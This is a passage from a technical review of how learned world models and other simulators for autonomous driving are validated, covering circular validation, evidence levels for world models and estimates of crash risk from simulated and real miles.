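Here ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results, n the number of paired drives and k the number of drives with only a simulated result. In one test, 138 paired events at intersections gave as precise an estimate as about 807 real events alone. That is an 83% reduction in variance, which requires a correlation of at least 0.91 under the formula. This result is probably the source of the claim on an NVIDIA marketing page that simulated drives reduce the variance of important real-world metrics "by up to 83%".

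A correlation this high is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the simulator's numbers are right, since a simulator that always reported half the real value would have a correlation of 1. The result also concerns averages. Luo and colleagues stress that measuring rare, extreme outcomes and targeting known failures are critical to validation, and that their method does neither.

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a way to test planners on synthetic views of possible future positions, which are prepared in advance rather than rendered while the car drives. Across 83 planners, the scores correlated strongly with closed-loop results, which also came from a simulator rather than real roads. The method needed a sixth as many interactions with the environment as closed-loop testing.

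*Cam2Sim* (2026) compares a steering network's behaviour in three settings: a real drive that a research car recorded on a public urban road, plain images from a CARLA reconstruction of that road, and images from Gaussian splatting. The comparison can show whether the more realistic images bring the steering closer to that of the real drive, though the validation is preliminary and covers one scenario.

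Researchers now rank planners on benchmarks such as AlpaSim, NVIDIA's open-source closed-loop simulator, which renders reconstructed scenes along the path the planner chooses. In the AlpaSim tests that *Lao Siji* (2026) reports, the other road users replay their recorded movements regardless of what the tested car does. If the tested car brakes for a pedestrian whom the recorded driver had passed, a car behind may carry on as recorded and hit it, which is a false alarm. A pedestrian who stepped back from the recorded car will also step back if the tested car arrives later and faster, which can create false confidence.

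Replay can also affect comparisons between driving models. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) reports that a new driving model collided in 4.2% of its test runs, against 6.9% for an older model about five times its size. A drop in rear collisions accounts for 2.3 of the 2.7 percentage points of improvement. If the cars behind were replaying their recordings, some of that gain could come from driving more like the recorded driver rather than more safely.

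### How a world model generates a drive

OmniDreams is a world model. Engineers start a run with one image, a text description of the weather and light, and a simplified map in which lines mark the lanes and boxes mark the road users. The driving software issues a command, and AlpaSim calculates the car's new position and redraws the lines and boxes as seen from that position. OmniDreams then generates the next few camera images to match the redrawn map, and the driving software reacts to them. A memory of earlier images keeps the scene consistent, so a parked van does not change colour from one moment to the next.

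The model generates images in batches, eight at a time with one camera and sixteen with four cameras. If the video runs at 30 images a second, as the training recordings do, a batch lasts 0.27 s or 0.53 s. A brake command during one batch can change the images only from the next batch on, and a car at 50 km/h travels up to 3.7 m or 7.4 m before then. In the pedestrian test, where 0.1 s is the difference between a stop and a collision, engineers would have to check how the simulator accounts for this delay.

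OmniDreams has an advantage for validation because AlpaSim calculates the car's motion, so engineers can check the braking model against track tests as they would for a conventional simulator. Errors in the world model then appear as mismatches between the images and the simulator's records. For example, the simulator might place a pedestrian at 22 m while the images show one at 24 m, or none at all. Other world models predict the car's motion as part of the video, so even the stopping distance comes from the learned model.

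NVIDIA's researchers write that reconstruction struggles to go beyond the recorded corridor, add new content or show substantially new conditions. They expect a world model trained on large amounts of video to produce scenes such as a storm or a car with a mattress on its roof. Only the start of such a run can be based on a recording.

### What developers say about their learned simulators

Waymo builds its world model on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, and has adapted it to generate lidar data as well as camera images. Waymo's engineers can change the driving commands, the layout of the road and other road users, or the weather. For example, they use the model to test whether the Waymo car could have safely kept going in a situation where it yielded. Waymo's examples also include simulated scenes with a tornado and an elephant.

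Waymo says its model stays realistic on routes where reconstruction fails. Its announcement supports this with videos but gives no measurements of how often the driving software behaves the same in generated and real scenes. There may be no real lidar data to compare with the simulated elephant. Waymo says its most realistic simulations start from ordinary dashcam footage, but the model still has to generate the lidar data because dashcams record none.

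Wayve's *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that generates video from several cameras, with controls for the car's motion, other road users, the surroundings and the road layout. The British company released its successor, GAIA-3, in December 2025. *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025) reports Wayve's claims that early studies show simulated tests closely matching real driving results, and that it now rejects a fifth as many synthetic tests as before. The article gives no figures for the agreement with real driving. The lower rejection rate shows that more of the generated tests meet Wayve's own standard, but not that their results are correct. Wayve is also working with the University of Warwick on DriveSafeSim, a UK government-funded project to validate generative world models for safety evaluation, which could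 provide a more independent check.

NVIDIA combines both kinds of simulator. According to NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicle Simulation and Validation*, its NuRec software reconstructs recorded drives, its Cosmos models generate variations in weather, light and rare events, and developers test their driving software on the results in AlpaSim. Developers who use this toolchain in a safety case would need to identify which runs were reconstructed and which were generated, because they can check far more of a reconstructed run against a recording than of a generated one.

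Waabi, a developer of self-driving trucks, uses a stricter test than visual likeness, calling a simulator realistic if the system drives in it much as it would in the same real situation. It says that a simulator is otherwise useless for an informed safety case. This definition suits the pedestrian test because it allows crude images as long as the car brakes at the right moment. There is little public evidence that world models meet this standard. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, concludes in an issue brief that no existing benchmark is adequate for policymakers to evaluate a world model for safety-critical use.

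### Actions that recorded drivers rarely took

NVIDIA trained OmniDreams on about 21,500 hours of driving in 15 countries, with test drivers choosing the actions. Careful drivers seldom brake at the limit of the tyres, mount a kerb or drive towards a pedestrian. If they brake at 7 m/s² once in every 1,000 hours, the training data contain about 20 such stops, on different roads and at different speeds. With so few examples, a world model may predict a stop like this incorrectly, and testing faulty driving software is especially likely to require such predictions.

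A world model learns the probability of the next image given the current image and an action, but only for the combinations that occurred in the recordings. It has to extrapolate for the rest. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) calls this the action-coverage gap. Statisticians know the problem as off-policy evaluation, which means using data from one driver to estimate how another would perform. The estimate is reliable only where the two drivers behave alike.

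More driving data does not necessarily help. NVIDIA removes repetitive clips, such as straight motorway driving, and gives more weight to rare weather, construction zones and vulnerable road users. This increases the share of unusual scenes, but it can't add a manoeuvre that no test driver made.

A model can also learn the wrong cause from the recordings. Drivers brake hard mostly because something is in the way, so hard braking and obstacles occur together. If the tested software brakes for no reason, a model that has learned this association might generate an obstacle, making the ghost braking look justified. The University of York similarly notes that predictive models in general can learn that poor visibility goes with more collisions, whereas a safety argument requires knowing how worse visibility affects safety.

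Developers can add dangerous driving, such as emergency stops and collisions, from a conventional simulator to a world model's training data. The world model then learns how cars behave in these events from that simulator, including any error in the simulator's tyre or brake model.

This problem affects reconstruction less when a separate vehicle model calculates the car's motion, because the stopping distance then does not depend on how the recorded driver braked. An unusual manoeuvre can still take the camera off the recorded path, where the images get worse.

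### The admissibility ladder

In July 2026, Oefinger and colleagues proposed requiring five levels of evidence about a world model before accepting its test results. They adapted the levels from existing practice for accrediting simulators and from safety standards that require developers to declare the conditions in which a system works. The last column applies each level to the pedestrian test.

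| Level | What it establishes | Evidence it requires | Pedestrian test |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, generation quality | The video is coherent, which says nothing about the verdict | Scores for visual quality and smooth motion | The street and the pedestrian look real |
| L1, action-robust | Different actions lead to different futures | Generated runs that follow the commanded action | The car slows down when the software brakes |
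| L2, envelope-declared | Verdicts are valid within stated conditions and for a stated length of time | Comparison with real behaviour, a limit on the length of a run, and refusal of inputs outside the stated conditions | The car stops in about the same distance as on a track, and the model refuses to simulate ice |
| L3, failure-attributable | Engineers can tell a simulator failure from a failure of the driving software | Known signs of simulator failure and a method for assigning the cause | A collision due to late braking is distinguishable from one with a pedestrian who appeared from nowhere |
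| L4, verdict-transfer-validated | Good results in simulation predict good results in reality, within the stated conditions | A measured correlation between simulated and real results | Software that avoids the simulated pedestrian also avoids a dummy on a track |

A model must satisfy each level before it can qualify for the next. L1 requires only that the run respond to the command, so a car that slows too little or too much still passes. A verdict counts as evidence in a safety argument only at L4.

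Oefinger and colleagues argue that a generative model needs such a ladder because its gap to reality cannot be measured, as no recording exists of the futures it invents. This goes too far, because engineers can perform the same manoeuvre on a track and compare the motion, as L2 requires. The argument does hold for situations that nobody can stage, which are the ones for which developers most want world models.

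### Testing Vista and Epona

The team applied the lower levels to two world models with publicly available weights, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025), which both accept a planned path as a command. The test covered 400 nuScenes clips, spread evenly over eight manoeuvres such as curves, starts and stops. For each clip, the team used a learned estimator to recover the path from the generated video, then compared it with the commanded path.

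| Measure | Better | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from real video (FVD, a video version of the Fréchet distance) | Lower | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| The same, with features that respond more to motion | Lower | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Distance between generated and real sets of paths | Lower | 2.72 | 2.59 |
| Share of commanded manoeuvres followed | Higher | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Average distance from the commanded path | Lower | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
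| Runs that end within 3 m of the commanded end point | Higher | 8% | 28% |
| Longest run with an average error of at most 1.8 m | Higher | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista produces better video than Epona but follows commands less often. Both follow commands more often than the 0.125 expected by chance, so both pass L1. A developer who chose by video quality would pick Vista, which carries out the wrong manoeuvre two times out of three.

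The reversal shows that a model can produce better video but follow commands less accurately. Two models are too few to show how often this happens, as Oefinger and colleagues acknowledge. The models also differ in design, training data and size, so the test can't explain the reversal. The team also handled the models differently, scoring existing Vista videos but generating Epona's themselves with an adapter that translated the commands into Epona's format. On real clips, the estimator's own error averaged 0.77 m, too small to explain the 2.2 m difference between the models.

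The valid horizons, 1.6 s for Vista and 3.2 s for Epona, are the longest runs in which the average error stayed within half a lane width. This limit is too loose for the pedestrian test. The car needs about 2.5 s to stop from 50 km/h, including the 0.5 s delay, so Vista's horizon ends while the car is still moving. Epona's covers the whole stop, but at its drift rate of 0.53 m per second, the average error after 2.5 s is about 1.3 m, which equals the entire margin in the first version of the test. Stopping is also one of the manoeuvres that both models followed poorly, so the braking error may well be larger than the average over all eight manoeuvres.

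The horizons measure how long the models follow commands, not how long they match reality. A model could carry out every brake command exactly and still show a car stopping on ice as quickly as on dry asphalt. Oefinger and colleagues did not compare the models' reactions with measured vehicle dynamics or test whether a model can detect and refuse inputs outside its training conditions. L2 requires both, so neither model has passed that level. They did not test L3 or L4. They also leave open whether the five levels are sufficient and in the right order.

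### Evidence from robotics on rankings

Robotics researchers have come closer to the L4 test, because a robot arm can repeat a task many times without danger. Oefinger and colleagues cite WorldGym (2025), which evaluates robot-arm policies inside a world model, as showing that the model's rankings can correlate with rankings on real robots. They also cite Target-Bench, a benchmark in which video world models plan paths for legged robots. The best model scored only 0.341 out of 1, although its videos looked convincing. The two results suggest that a world model can help compare policies on some tasks, but that convincing videos do not indicate which tasks those are.

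As with conventional simulators, a correct ranking lets a developer choose between versions but does not support a pass verdict. Suppose three versions of a driving program avoid a pedestrian in 99%, 95% and 90% of runs in a world model, and in 90%, 80% and 70% of runs on a track. The world model ranks the versions correctly, but the best version fails ten times as often on the track as in the model.

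Rankings are also easiest to get right when the candidates differ widely. A world model may reliably distinguish a good policy from a poor one but fail to rank two successive versions of the same driving software, whose failure rates might differ by a fraction of a percentage point. To check whether it ranks them correctly, a developer would need physical tests precise enough to detect the difference. For failures as rare as collisions with pedestrians, simulation was supposed to replace those tests.

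## Circular validation of learned simulators

Physical tests of a learned simulator are slow and expensive, so developers also check it against things they already have, such as recorded drives, networks that score video and the driving software itself. The simulator has often learned from the same drives or networks. When the simulator and the check share an error, the check doesn't reveal it.

Oefinger and colleagues trace the problem to what they call a trust inversion. In conventional simulation, engineers use a simulator they trust to evaluate software they do not yet trust. A world model is itself an unverified learned system, so engineers need independent evidence about both the simulator and the software.

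### When a check is circular

A check is circular with respect to a particular error if the simulator would pass it whether or not it had that error. A ratio expresses how much a pass is worth:

strength of a pass = P(pass | no error) / P(pass | error)

Suppose a simulator that draws all pedestrians correctly passes a check 95% of the time, and one that leaves out people in dark clothing passes 10% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the simulator is free of this error by 9.5, the ratio of the two pass rates. If the network that does the checking also overlooks people in dark clothing, the faulty simulator passes 95% of the time too, so the ratio is 1 and a pass provides no information about the error. The same check may still be good at finding a missing lane line, so engineers have to assess circularity separately for each type of error.

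In their mapping, Lambertenghi and colleagues separate the real-world information used to build a test method from the evidence used to evaluate it. The distinction matters because a simulator built entirely from real recordings still has no independent check if those recordings, or anything derived from them, also serve as the reference.

### Shared recordings and shared networks

A world model and the driving software tested in it can learn from the same recorded drives. If nobody in those drives crosses a road at night in a wheelchair, the world model is unlikely to generate such a person and the software has not learned to detect one. Software that imitates the recorded drivers also tends to choose the actions they chose, which keeps the test runs within the range of recorded actions, where the world model is most accurate.

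A learned simulator and the driving software tested in it can learn the same wrong cause. In *ACT-Bench* (2024), Arai, Ishihara and colleagues commanded a world model to stop the car behind another vehicle, and the vehicle in front stopped as well, which they call causal misalignment. This probably happens because recorded drivers often stop in response to the car ahead stopping, so the two events occur together in the training data. Driving software trained on the same data might also expect the car ahead to stop, and the simulated run would appear to confirm that expectation.

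A simulator and a detector trained on separate recordings can still share errors if both start from the same network, pretrained on a large image collection. Suppose this network computes almost the same features for a person in a dark coat at dusk as for the hedge behind them. If the simulator's training penalises differences between the features of real and simulated images, leaving the person out adds almost no penalty. The detector can't distinguish the person from the hedge either. The simulated image shows a hedge, the detector reports no pedestrian, and the test counts this as correct.

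Realism scores can share blind spots with the simulator. The Fréchet Video Distance relies on features from I3D, a network for recognising actions. Differences between real and generated video that these features don't capture have no effect on the score, and the simulator's training will not have corrected them if it was guided by a similar network. The choice of network also affects how simulators compare. Epona trailed Vista by 5% with I3D features and by 67% with features more sensitive to motion.

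### The pedestrians a labeller misses

A simulator built from recordings needs a record of where each road user was. Labelling millions of images by hand takes too long, so developers use an automatic labeller, a program that draws a box around each road user it detects. The simulator then places one simulated road user for each box, so anyone the labeller misses is absent from the simulation.

Suppose the labeller misses 2% of pedestrians. The detector under test misses 60% of the pedestrians the labeller missed but only 0.5% of the rest, because dark clothing and partial cover make people hard for both programs to find. The table shows the results for 10,000 pedestrians.

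| | Pedestrians | Missed by the detector | In the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the labeller | 9,800 | 49 (0.5%) | Yes |
| Missed by the labeller | 200 | 120 (60%) | No |
| All | 10,000 | 169 (1.69%) | |

The same result follows from a formula in which m is the labeller's miss rate, q the detector's miss rate for the people the labeller missed, and r its miss rate for everyone else:

true miss rate = m × q + (1 − m) × r = 0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.005 = 1.69%

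Even if the simulator is perfect in every other way, the simulated test measures only r, so it gives 0.5%, less than a third of the true rate. Running the test a million times only makes that estimate more precise. The error also misdirects development. If engineers halve r to 0.25%, the simulated miss rate halves, but the true rate falls only to 1.45%, because 120 of the original 169 misses involve people the simulator does not contain.

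Schnitzer and colleagues list inaccurate labels and problems with synthetic data as separate safety concerns, and advise dealing with each early so that it does not spread to later stages. In this example, the inaccurate labels cause the problem with the synthetic data.

### Tuning the simulator and training inside it

Engineers often adjust a simulator until its results match reality. If they judge the match by how the system under test behaves, they may fit the simulator to that system instead of to the world. Suppose a detector misses 8% of pedestrians in real images taken at dusk but 3% in simulated ones, and the engineers add noise to the simulated images until it misses 8% there too. The tuning guarantees this agreement, so it is no longer evidence that the simulator is realistic. If the real misses came from low contrast, a new detector that handles noise better will miss far fewer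 pedestrians in the simulator but hardly any fewer on the road. The best settings in the calibration by Cheng and colleagues also depended on the detector.

Tuning can also lower a simulator's measured error while making it less useful. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examines a learned simulator for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. After twenty small training updates on data from the physics it was meant to reproduce, the simulator had lower prediction error both one step and eight steps ahead, but control policies trained in it could no longer walk. Among the simulators trained from scratch, the better ones had higher one-step error, so a developer who selected for low one-step error would have chosen a worse simulator.

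The dependence is stronger when the tested system learned to drive in the same simulator later used to test it. *Paracosm* (2019), which presents a tool for testing driving software in generated scenes, reports that many networks trained on real data did not work well in simulation and were retrained there. This is a reasonable way to demonstrate a testing tool, but the results apply to networks fitted to the simulator's images.

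Software that learns by trial and error can also exploit the simulator's mistakes. If simulated pedestrians never stop halfway across the road, the software may learn to pass close behind them without slowing down. This will never cause a collision in that simulator, but on a real street the software will eventually meet someone who hesitates. More tests in the same simulator will not reveal the fault, though a simulator with a different pedestrian model might.

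### The experimenter's regress

In 1985, the sociologist Harry Collins described a similar loop in physics, which he called the experimenters' regress. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), he argued that scientists consider a result correct if a properly working instrument produced it, but consider an instrument to be working properly if it gives correct results. A developer enters the same loop by trusting a simulator because the driving software behaves in it as expected, and trusting the software because it does well in the simulator.

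The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), last revised in 2026, describes a recent account that treats simulations as scientific instruments whose fitness remains unclear while engineers refine and calibrate them. During that time, an unexpected collision can result from a fault in either the simulator or the software being tested.

Collins's main example was the physicist Joseph Weber, who reported detecting gravitational waves when six other experiments found none. Nobody had detected the waves before, so physicists had no earlier result to show what a good instrument should record. Collins argued that calibrating an instrument with a substitute signal gives no independent reason to trust the instrument, and that the physicists ended the dispute by negotiation, influenced by their careers and other interests.

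The philosopher Allan Franklin disagrees. Weber's critics sent acoustic pulses of known energy into their detectors and recorded them, but the pulses did not show up under Weber's method of analysis. The critics also exchanged data and programs, and analysed their own data with Weber's preferred method without finding his effect. Weber had even reported simultaneous signals in two detectors from data recorded four hours apart. Franklin concludes that the physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's results, although they applied no formal rule. Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, takes the core of this reply to be that calibration can validate results independently of how physicists interpret them.

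A braking test can calibrate a simulator because engineers measure the car's speed and stopping distance with instruments that had no part in building the simulator. Collins's objection still applies where only a substitute is available. A dummy on rails stands in for a running child, for example, and the track test cannot show how closely the two resemble each other. For a scene such as Waymo's simulated tornado, engineers don't even have a substitute.

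### Dependence that does little harm

A shared source matters only if it leads to errors on the same cases. In the labelling example, the labeller overlooks 2% of pedestrians. If the detector missed only 0.5% of those people, the true miss rate would be 0.5%, the same as in simulation.

Shared knowledge is also harmless when it has strong support from elsewhere. A simulator and the analysis of a track test both rely on the laws of motion, and reviewers need not treat that as a weakness. A harder case is Giacomo Morpurgo's search for free quarks, whose charge would be one or two thirds of an electron's. His apparatus at first measured a continuous range of charges. After moving its plates further apart, he obtained only whole multiples of the electron's charge and reported that he had found no quarks. The sociologist Andrew Pickering sees this as bringing the apparatus and the theory into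 mutual support. The same description could apply to a simulator that engineers tune until it gives the results they expect.

The encyclopedia replies that Morpurgo's apparatus had failed a check against something already known, because experiments had strongly supported whole units of charge since Robert Millikan's work. By the same reasoning, engineers may tune simulated brakes to measured stopping distances and then use the simulator at other speeds, if they also check it against measurements at some of those speeds. This reasoning does not justify tuning simulated images until a detector behaves as they expect.

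A failure in a dependent test can also be informative. If software fails in the simulator it was trained in, familiarity with the simulator cannot explain the failure. Circularity mainly weakens the evidence from passes, which is what a safety case relies on.

### Ways to break the loop

A few physical tests can reveal a detector's errors. Suppose a detector misses people in dark coats 60% of the time. If engineers place a dummy in a dark coat in front of the car, the chance that the detector finds it in all of ten independent runs is about 1 in 10,000. But someone has to think of the dark coat, which is unlikely if the team picks its track tests from simulated scenarios. The track test is also less independent of the simulator if the two share other inputs, as when Fremont and colleagues used one road map for both.

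Testing a learned simulator on held-out drives, which were not used to train it, can show whether it has memorised its training data. What else the test can show depends on which drives the engineers hold out.

| Held back | Error the check can reveal | What can remain shared |
|---|---|---|
| Short clips from the recorded drives | Memorising single clips | Streets, light and people in neighbouring clips |
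| Whole drives on other streets | Memorising streets | City, cameras and labeller |
| Drives in another city | Habits of one city's traffic | Cameras, labeller and pretrained networks |
| Drives with another camera and labels made by hand | Faults of the original camera and labeller | Pretrained networks, and people whom human labellers overlook |

Holding back drives does not solve the labelling problem if the same labeller processes them. The 2% of pedestrians are then missing from the reference labels too, and the detector's miss rate on the real images also comes out at 0.5%. Because the simulated and real results agree exactly, the developer might present the agreement as a successful validation.

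Engineers can use another type of sensor, such as lidar, to look for pedestrians the camera-based labeller missed. If the lidar finds 180 of the 200, and the detector misses 60% of those as before, the measured miss rate becomes 157 out of 9,980, or 1.57%, close to the true 1.69%. But dark fabric can also reflect little infrared light, and if the lidar finds only 100 of the 200, the measured rate is 1.10%. The people it fails to find may also be harder than average for the detector, which would make the true rate higher than 1.69%. A thermal camera detects body heat instead of reflected light, so its errors should overlap less with the camera's, but none of the three sensors can detect a person hidden behind a van.

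**Separately developed models.** The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that when very different kinds of microscope show the same pattern of dots in a cell, the pattern is unlikely to be an artefact, because each instrument has its own errors. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) applies a similar idea by running a test in three simulators and assuming that a failure in all of them is a real defect. For learned simulators, as for conventional ones, this inference depends on how independent the simulators' errors are. The rule also checks only failures, so it cannot detect a pedestrian missing from all three simulators.

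Learned simulators from different developers may be less independent than they look. Vista and Terra, the world model Arai and colleagues built for their own benchmark, have different designs, but both were trained on nuScenes and a large collection of YouTube driving videos. Oefinger and colleagues suggest using disagreement between several models as a warning that an input lies outside their training conditions. Models with the same gap in their data can agree on a wrong answer, so the warning may not appear. Oefinger and colleagues also mention conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets error limits from a calibration sample. Its guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same distribution as the sample, and a sample drawn from automatic labels leaves out the people the labeller missed.

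### The ACT-Estimator, a partly anchored check

Arai and colleagues trained the ACT-Estimator, the learned estimator used to score Vista and Epona, on four-second clips from nuScenes to recognise the car's manoeuvre and reconstruct its path. They took the correct path for each clip from the vehicle's recorded position, so the reference did not depend on a network's interpretation of the images. On 8,407 clips kept out of the training, the estimated path was 0.81 m from the correct one on average, close to the 0.77 m that Oefinger and colleagues found, and the estimator identified the manoeuvre correctly 94% of the time.

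These results tie the estimator to a physical measurement, but only for real video. They may also somewhat overstate its accuracy. Arai and colleagues chose the 8,407 clips at random. nuScenes has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, enough for only 5,000 four-second clips that do not overlap. Many of the test clips must therefore overlap with one another, and probably with training clips.

Generated video has no recorded position to check an estimator against. An estimator that has learned how real streets move past a camera may misread a world model's distortions, and the test on real clips would not show this. Vista also learned from nuScenes, so it and the estimator might share mistakes about how a manoeuvre looks. The finding that Vista followed only 31% of commands is fairly robust against one form of dependence, because an estimator too lenient towards Vista would have overstated that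 figure. Oefinger and colleagues reproduced the 31% with the same estimator and videos, which confirms their software set-up but provides no further evidence of the estimator's accuracy.

Engineers could pass real clips with a known path through the part of the world model that compresses and redraws images, then check whether the estimator still recovers the path. This would test how well the estimator tolerates the model's visual distortions, but not how it handles cars that move in impossible ways.

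The ACT-Estimator is also too coarse for the pedestrian test. On real clips of a stopping car, its error at the end of the path averaged 1.41 m, more than the 1.3 m margin. Even for a stationary car, its error averaged 0.76 m. DROID-SLAM, a separate method that reconstructs the camera's motion from scene geometry, was off by only 0.06 m for stationary cars. But its error over all manoeuvres averaged 7.52 m, mostly because it overestimated distances. Engineers could use DROID-SLAM to confirm that a car has stopped and the ACT-Estimator to judge how it moved before that. In this set-up, DROID-SLAM takes its distances from a learned depth network, so it isn't completely independent of learned models either.

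### Measuring shared errors

Separate networks can share many errors, as Gottschalk and colleagues found on simple image tasks. The study of the legged robot is closer to the case of a simulator used to evaluate a system. The researchers ran a trusted control policy in 19 fine-tuned versions of the simulator and compared the results with the target physics. This comparison was better than eight-step prediction error at ranking the versions by the quality of the policies trained in them.

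According to the study, the method may measure only how far each version had moved from the simulator in which the trusted policy was trained. A version could then score well without resembling the robot. Using several trusted policies, each trained in a different simulator, would help to show whether a high score reflects similarity to the robot or to the policy's original simulator. The main data set also contained only four independent recordings, which limits what the study can show about long runs.

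For driving, developers could compare two detectors that perform equally well on real images. Detector A learned from the same drives as the simulator, and detector B learned from others:

extra credit = (simulated score of A − real score of A) − (simulated score of B − real score of B)

Suppose both detectors find 95% of real pedestrians, but in simulation A finds 99% and B finds 97%. The simulator overstates A's detection rate by 4 points and B's by 2, so the shared drives may explain the extra 2 points for A. The detectors should be as alike as possible in every other respect to support that conclusion.

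Overlap between a labeller's errors and a detector's is easier to measure. Engineers can have people check 1,000 pedestrians in the original recordings, with help from another sensor, and count how many both programs missed. At the rates in the labelling example, they should find about 12, compared with an expected 0.3 if the two programs' errors were unrelated.

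## Estimating crash risk from simulated driving

A developer can correct a simulated miss rate by counting the pedestrians that a labeller and a detector both miss, but this does not give the car's crash rate. Road testing could in principle measure the crash rate without a simulator.

### The mileage that road testing needs

If a car has a probability p of a fatal crash in any given mile, it completes n miles without one with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A developer can claim with 95% confidence that p is below a target only if a car exactly at the target would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record:

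(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ −ln(0.05)/p ≈ 3/p

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied this rule to the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on US roads. The car would have to cover 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. The death rate was almost the same in 2025, at 1.10, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026).

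The requirement rises to about 435 million miles if one death occurs during the test, and 578 million if two do. Measuring the rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for the same hundred cars.

Gottschalk and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for Germany. They also considered testing the car's perception directly on labelled images. Even on their most favourable assumptions, this would take 1.5 trillion images and cost 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

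Estimating the risk of less severe outcomes takes far fewer miles. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same rule requires about 4 million miles without an injury, so road data can already answer some questions. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. In its own comparison, Waymo counts about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, where it would expect 58 from human drivers on the same streets. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) cites a separate study by the US insurers' research institute, which found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over 50 million miles, although the overall crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than for human drivers.

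Waymo's distance almost equals the 275 million miles in the calculation, but it doesn't complete the test because the calculation assumes one unchanged system, no deaths, and the same mix of roads as the benchmark. Waymo's distance built up over years, and its comparison covers ordinary streets in five urban areas, without motorways. According to Clubic, Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. Road data also can't support the decision to release a new software version, because they arrive only after the cars are on the road.

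### Why simulated miles do not add to real ones

A developer with 100 million real miles and 10 billion simulated miles, all without a death, might put the total into the formula and get a limit of 0.03 deaths per 100 million miles, about 1/37 of the rate for human drivers.

The formula assumes that every mile is a random sample of the driving the car will do, whereas simulated miles are samples of what the simulator contains. The real rate has two parts:

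real death rate = rate from causes the simulator reproduces + rate from causes it leaves out

Simulated miles can put an upper limit on crash risk only for situations the simulator reproduces. Only real miles can limit the risk from everything else, such as a pedestrian the labeller missed. After 100 million real miles without a death, the 95% upper limit on that remaining risk is 3 deaths per 100 million miles, almost three times the human rate, and more simulated miles will not lower it.

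Developers therefore use simulation to calculate the crash rate from separate inputs, each of which they can check against reality.

### How often each scenario occurs

Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, describe the calculation. They work at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. For each scenario in the ODD, engineers multiply how often it occurs by the probability of a crash and the severity of the crash, then add up the products:

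risk = Σ exposure × crash probability × severity

Exposure comes from recordings of ordinary driving over long distances, and the other two inputs come from simulation. The table shows an invented example, in which severity is the probability that a crash causes a serious injury.

| Scenario | Occurrences per million km | Crash probability | Severity | Serious-injury crashes per million km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
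| A pedestrian steps out close ahead | 2 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.030 |
| A car cuts in closely | 400 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.0008 |
| A wheelchair user crosses an unlit road | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.002 |

The pedestrian scenario accounts for over 90% of the total, so an error in the estimate of how often people step out changes the result almost proportionally. If the figure of 2 per million km comes from four such events in 2 million km of recordings, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 5. The pedestrian scenario's contribution could then be anywhere from 0.008 to 0.077, and more simulated runs would not narrow that range.

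The wheelchair user would probably not appear in these recordings at all. A scenario that never occurs in 2 million km of recordings may still occur up to 1.5 times per million km, by the same rule of three that gives the mileage for road testing. Op den Camp and de Gelder call for cooperation between the owners of scenario databases, who each tend to collect data in a limited area and in their own format. European research projects are building a common way to search the databases and developing measures of how well the selected scenarios cover an ODD.

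Exposure can also depend on the car. If a cautious automated car leaves long gaps, other drivers may cut in front of it more often than they did with the human drivers in the recordings. Engineers can check this on the road fairly early, because cut-ins are frequent.

To compare the total with human drivers, the developer also needs a human rate in the same unit. Waymo gives the US figures for 2022 as 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A simulation of one car counts how often that car crashes, so 3.3 is the right comparison. A simulated rate of 2.5 is better than that, but would look worse than human driving if compared with 1.9. Human drivers also fail to report many crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes, using an estimate that 32% of them are never reported to the police.

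### Replayed and reactive road users

The crash probability in each scenario depends on what other people do. Suppose the car in the pedestrian test stops from 50 km/h in 20.7 m, and another car follows 15 m behind at the same speed. The table shows how the outcome varies with the simulated driver of the following car, who can also brake at 7 m/s².

| Driver behind | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Replays a recording in which nobody braked | Hits the stationary car at 50 km/h |
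| Reacts after 1 s | Stops 8 m behind it |
| Reacts after 2 s, perhaps after looking at a phone | Hits it at about 33 km/h |

The simulated crash probability is 100% with replayed traffic and zero with a reactive model in which every driver pays attention. The real probability is roughly the share of following drivers who would react too late, which neither simulation estimates. Switching from replay to the reactive model removes a false alarm but may make a developer overconfident that the system is safe.

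Replayed road users take less computing time to simulate than reactive ones, and Luo and colleagues measured how well results with the first predict results with the second. They used nuPlan, a public set of recorded drives with a simulator for testing planners. In scenes at intersections, the correlation between the two kinds of run was only about 0.43 for whether the car came within one second of a collision, so the replayed runs explained less than a fifth of the variation in the reactive ones. In scenes near long vehicles, the correlation was 0.79 for a measure of distance from a reference path. Replay therefore seems to predict reactive results least well where the interaction between road users matters most, although both kinds of run came from a simulator.

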